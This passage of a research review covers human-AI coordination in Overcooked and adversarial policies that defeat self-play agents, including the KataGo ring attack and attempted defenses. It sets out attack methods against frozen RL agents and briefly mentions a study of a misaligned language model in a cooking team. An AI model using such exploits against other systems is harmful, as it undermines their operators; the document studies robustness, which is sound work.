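Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, put variety to a much harder test at DeepMind. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately so that they develop different habits. It saves three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and one from the end of training. A new agent then trains with all the saved versions, which no longer learn.

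In a study with 114 people, the new agent's teams delivered more soups than those of the self-play, population-trained and clone-trained agents, and people preferred it to all of them. Training with beginners and half-trained partners was essential. With a proxy human, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, but only 4.7 if it had trained with experts alone. The study also confirmed the 2019 finding that clone-trained agents do better with people than self-play agents do. However, the clones had less data to learn from this time, since Strouse and colleagues collected five recordings per layout, compared with about 16 for Carroll and colleagues. The result shows that an agent can do well in this game without human data, but it is less clear that it would beat an agent that made the best use of human data.

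People also have preferences that no pool of self-play agents contains. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent still added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all pursued the official reward, so none had preferences of their own. Learning about a person need not take much data, though. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a model that starts with a broad prior over how people might act and updates it during a single game. It used far less data than imitation-based models but predicted people's behavior and worked with them equally well.

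### How much of the problem is unfamiliar situations?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the rival explanation more directly in *OvercookedV2*, and illustrated the distinction with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of many buttons, each of which can light an odd- or an even-numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. They don't need to agree on anything, but a Bob who has trained with an Alice who always presses the same button fails with Alices who press other buttons, because he has never seen their bulbs lit. A Bob who has trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with all of them.

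To see whether Overcooked-AI was like this, they trained ten self-play agents for each layout and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more, still in self-play, but started these agents' practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. The table gives average scores.

| Layout | Self-play, with itself | Self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with itself | Varied starts, with strangers |
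|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting points more than doubled the scores with strangers in the ring and the circuit, and almost removed the problem in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations and is a poor test of coordination. That seems right for AI partners, although a gap of 71 points out of 118 remained in the ring.

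This is less clear for people. Self-play agents had no trouble with one another in Cramped Room, but in 2019 the human-aware agent did better than they did when paired with a real person. Gessler and colleagues saw a likely reason when they tried out the 2019 agents. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents, including the human-aware ones, would stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. People create situations that no self-play agent creates, so pairing agents with each other does not reveal this weakness.

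OvercookedV2 adds kitchens where familiarity is not enough. In one, only one chef can see which recipe to cook and must tell the other. Self-play agents invented private signals and averaged 154 points with themselves but −55 with strangers. Varied starting points raised the score with strangers only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play raised it to 46, still far below the 154 that self-play agents averaged with themselves.

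### Many kitchens, one partner

Carroll and colleagues had proposed training one agent to work in any layout. They thought self-play agents might have to learn general habits like those people use if they had to handle so many situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their program can generate up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable kitchens, and their agent practiced with itself in kitchens it generated for three billion timesteps. They kept the five original layouts out of training.

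Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The many-kitchens agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had. It scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves. But people rated the many-kitchens agent the best to work with, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that staying out of people's way can lower the score, especially when the person is playing badly.

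The hunch in the 2019 paper was largely correct. Self-play can produce a decent partner for people without any human data, if the practice is varied enough. This counts against the strongest reading of the paper, but its narrower finding that self-play in a single kitchen does badly with people has held up.

Training in many different places has limits too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the many-kitchens method in a simpler game, where two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. With a new partner in a new place, it scored about half as much as their own method, which varies both partners and places and trains the agent to predict what will happen next. In Overcooked-AI, 73 people tried six agents, and theirs got the best scores, though E3T was not among the six.

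In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get varied training partners without building new kitchens. They penalize each partner for entering certain situations, so it has to find another way to do the task. In a game where four agents must each go to a different goal, their agents scored 957 with partners they hadn't trained with. The best older method scored 236, although all the older methods scored over 940 when their agents played with themselves.

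### Partners who adapt, and language models

All these training partners have fixed policies, while people change how they play as they get to know an agent. Carroll and colleagues had listed this as a limitation, since an agent trained with an unchanging clone cannot learn to use a person's ability to adapt. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by first training partners that adapt to a set of fixed agents, then freezing those partners and training the final agent with them. In a kitchen where both chefs must settle on one of three recipes without talking, the final agent learned when to wait and when to take the lead. In a test with 25 people, a small sample, it succeeded more often than rival agents.

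Language models learn from human writing and can reason about a partner, so they might seem to avoid this problem. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) extends Overcooked-AI to teams of four language models, one of them misaligned. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models cope with unfamiliar partners in much simpler games.

In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob by leaving a light on or off, which uses no points. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. But strangers haven't agreed on which animal the light stands for, so they average zero points if they rely on it. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a total of 5.

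Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its choice as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. Results were mixed among newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

A short written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game, and the models consistently removed the wall. But the instruction also made them too cautious in games where the partners could have worked out a convention as they played. Hayler and colleagues have not yet tested it in Overcooked, where partners can watch each other and adjust during a game.

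## Adversarial policies: beating a trained agent by confusing it

Self-play prepares an agent badly for human teammates, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that it also leaves large gaps in the agent's preparation for opponents, even though every practice opponent is trying to win. They trained opponents that beat strong agents at simulated sports, in two of the games while lying on the ground. They posted the paper online in May 2019. CHAI announced on December 6 that ICLR had accepted it, and it appeared there in 2020.

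### Attacks without tampering

Researchers already knew that anyone who could alter an agent's inputs could make it fail. Changing a few pixels of a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a sloth for a race car. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues used the same kind of attack on agents that played four Atari video games. It worked on agents trained with each of the three RL algorithms they tried, though agents trained with two of the algorithms were more resistant. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Jernej Kos and Dawn Song found that such alterations were about ten times as effective as random noise.

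Adam Gleave, a graduate student of Russell's, doubted that real attackers would work this way. Someone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings has easier ways to break the robot. Other drivers can't add noise to the pixels of a self-driving car's camera or make a building disappear, but they can change what the camera sees by how they drive. Gleave and his colleagues therefore asked whether an opponent could defeat an agent purely through its actions in a shared environment.

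In their setup, the attacker controls one player in a two-player zero-sum game. This adversary can play the victim as often as it likes and see what the victim does, but it cannot look inside the victim's neural network. Because the victim's policy is fixed, ordinary RL can search for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

Σ_t γ^t · *R*(*s*_t, *a*_t, *s*_t+1), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

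Here *s*_t is the state at timestep *t*, *a*_t is the adversary's action and *R* is the adversary's reward. The victim's response affects the next state, *s*_t+1. The discount γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments, makes later rewards count for less, so a win 100 timesteps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The adversary received a reward only when the game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

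### Four games and their victims

A team at OpenAI had built the games and trained the victims by self-play. Gleave's group used these agents so that nobody could blame the results on poor training. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints.

- In **Kick and Defend**, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalie. The adversary plays the goalie, who wins if the kicker does not score.
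- In **You Shall Not Pass**, a runner tries to cross a finish line and the adversary tries to stop it.
- In **Sumo Humans**, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and the last one standing wins.
- **Sumo Ants** is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary started from scratch and trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. (This leaves out the cost of finding good training settings, for which the researchers tried 100 random combinations.)

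### A blocker that never stands up

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position. It won 86% of games, while the normal blocker, which had trained with the runner, won 47%. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalie lay on the ground and wriggled without trying to stop the ball, and it also did better than normal opponents.

The adversary had mixed results in Sumo Humans. A player who falls over loses that game, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. It won about 87% of games against one victim, which kept falling over as it tried to tackle. It won about 63% and 44% against the other two, less than the best normal opponents did. Some of its wins may also be partly due to a change in scoring. Under OpenAI's rules, a game was a draw if a player fell before being touched, but Gleave and colleagues counted this as a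 loss for that player.

All these numbers come from the best of five training runs. This is a fair way to measure an attack, since an attacker can also pick the best run, but it doesn't show the typical result. OpenAI had released only one trained runner for You Shall Not Pass, so the most striking figures in the paper come from attacks on a single victim.

To find out why the adversary won, the researchers hid the opponent's movements from the victim. They left the victim's policy unchanged but replaced its observation of the opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. The table shows how often each blocker won.

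| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | 1% at most |

The blindfold made the runner do worse against a normal blocker, as expected. Against the adversary, the runner almost always lost when it could see and won 99% of games when blindfolded. The adversary therefore won because the sight of its body caused the runner's network to choose bad actions, not because it physically stopped the runner. More information can make a trained network do worse, although an ideal reasoner never expects this to happen to it, a fact the off-switch game relies on.

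Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behavior would have this effect, using one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the adversary's success there. The case is weaker in Kick and Defend, where a goalie can win simply because the kicker misses, and these opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

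The researchers also looked at activations, the values inside the victim's network as it plays. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by a normal opponent, then used it to measure how likely the activations produced by other opponents were. The adversary produced the least likely activations, less likely even than those produced by the random opponent.

Gleave guessed at the mechanism in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan (2020). A kicker might learn during self-play to adjust its step according to which way the goalie leans. If the goalie then puts its limbs in a far more extreme position than any in training, the kicker could adjust so much that it loses its balance. Gleave stressed that nobody really understood what was happening.

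On this account, an adversary should do better the more of the victim's input it controls. A humanoid opponent's joints supply 24 of the numbers the victim observes, and an ant's supply 15. In Sumo Ants, the adversary won at most 12% of games. But an ant is also much harder to knock off balance, because it has four legs and a low center of mass. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

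### What self-play misses

No opponent can exploit a player who follows a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge to one. The exploitability of a policy π measures how far it falls short:

exploitability(π) = max_α *u*(α, π) − *v*

Here *u*(α, π) is the average payoff of an opponent α against π, and *v* is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The rock-heavy player in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper gains an average of 0.25 a round, compared with 0 when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum payoff in a large game, but any adversary's average payoff gives a lower bound on it. Both sides have the same task in Sumo Humans, so *v* is 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An adversary that wins 87% of games averages at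 least 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, so that victim was very far from equilibrium.

One reason is that the games turned out to be non-transitive, meaning the players can't be ranked so that the higher-ranked one always wins. The normal blocker usually beats the blindfolded runner, who nearly always beats the adversary, who usually beats the sighted runner. Rock-paper-scissors works like this, but people don't expect it of soccer or sumo, where professionals reliably beat amateurs. Self-play depends on some transitivity, because without it an agent that learns to beat its latest version may not get better against other opponents.

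Another experiment suggests that self-play had settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes to either player's policy no longer help. The researchers took normal opponents, which already won many of their games, and trained them further against the frozen victim, but they did not improve. An adversary that started from a random network, with none of their learned behavior, found the weakness. Gleave told Filan that he had not expected this to work, since an untrained adversary almost never beats a capable victim and so has little to learn from, but his colleague Michael Dennis kept trying.

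### Retraining the victim

The obvious defense is to train the victim against its adversary. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim for 20 million timesteps, with half the games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave (2020) reported in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that the victim became only slightly worse against normal opponents.

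The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained victim, and a new adversary beat it by tripping it. This was still some progress, because tripping is a recognizable way to stop a runner. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* suggested on this basis that adversarial policies might be easier to defend against than other attacks, but later work on Go gives less reason for optimism.

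### Reception and doubts

The paper drew more press than most work on robustness. Besides the *MIT Technology Review* article of February 2020, Russell lists the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers and brief coverage by the news sites of *Science* and *Nature*. Gleave thought the videos of the flailing goalie were a big reason for the attention, and said his other papers of equal technical merit had received far less. He also thought people were wrong to see the work as only about security. An ordinary opponent could find the same weaknesses by chance, and the victims had passed all the tests that were standard in the field at the time.

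It is less clear how far the results apply to deployed systems. The experiments involved no physical machines, though *MIT Technology Review* raised the possibility of driverless cars going haywire at the sight of an arm-waving pedestrian. The victims were also frozen, so they could not learn from their losses. Gleave said he had some sympathy for them, since a chess player who forgot every game would eventually fall for something stupid too. But developers of safety-critical systems commonly freeze a model after testing it so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

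The victims also weren't very good athletes, so stronger agents might not have the same weaknesses. Gleave told Filan in 2020 that he expected even a top-level neural network to be vulnerable on its own. He expected a program like AlphaGo to be much harder to fool, because it looks several moves ahead and would work out the consequences of a stupid move.

### Superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, which learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Before each move, KataGo examines possible continuations, and the number of these "visits" measures how much it searches.

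Their first adversary beat KataGo's bare network, without search, in 99.9% of games. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary against the protected program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected network when it played without search. Against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits a move, which is already much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits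 a move, and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Search did help KataGo, as Gleave had predicted, but less than he had expected.

The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. This counts against the view that games like Go become more transitive as players improve.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other strong programs. The adversary itself transferred poorly to other programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero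 and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although a player that loses to amateurs would be expected to win no games against either.

Attacking KataGo did require more computing power because KataGo was stronger. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, compared with eight hours on four ordinary processor cores for the attack on the robots.

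### Defending a Go program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used just 32 visits. After more training, though, the adversary won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits, using a variation on the same strategy.

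Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied that defense and two others. In one, they alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim. In the other, they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this was why KataGo misjudged large rings.

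They then trained new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates when the defended program used 65,536 visits a move.

| Defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. A different adversary attacked each program, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses. The vision transformer was also weaker than KataGo, playing at roughly the level of the best humans. Still, every program in the table lost to a version of the ring attack that a human amateur could easily learn to stop.

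The nine rounds gave the program some protection, and the final version beat all the earlier adversaries. But one new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits and only 4% when it used 4,096. The program did not transfer what it had learned about one kind of ring well to other kinds, even those that would look similar to a person.

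KataGo's December 2023 network had another weakness, unrelated to rings. An adversary got it to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. This attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network's design as the main cause and considered self-play the most likely remaining one. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent that judges positions the same way, so its games are unlikely to expose errors in that judgment. The researchers inferred self-play's role by elimination, and they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might do better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers made a network significantly less vulnerable to the ring adversary, which had succeeded about 70% of the time. But KataGo's developers had found that resisting a known attack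 is easier than resisting new ones.

Adversaries also take a lot of computing power to train. In the nine-round defense, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power because it searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent.

Both Gleave and Wang had hoped that training against a varied population would work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in a competitive two-player game, using a league of opponents like AlphaStar's and a related method, PSRO, which builds a population by training new policies to beat mixtures of the old ones. Agents from these methods were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained as a single player. But an adversary trained for long enough against any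 of them won more than half its games, so none was close to equilibrium.

Adversarial methods are harder to apply to teamwork. In Overcooked, where all players receive the same payoff, an adversary can make its partner fail by refusing to cook, which reveals nothing about the partner's weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) introduces a training method that prevents this self-sabotage. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, agents trained this way developed different styles of play and still scored well with one another, whereas agents trained with two older adversarial methods sabotaged their games with unfamiliar partners.
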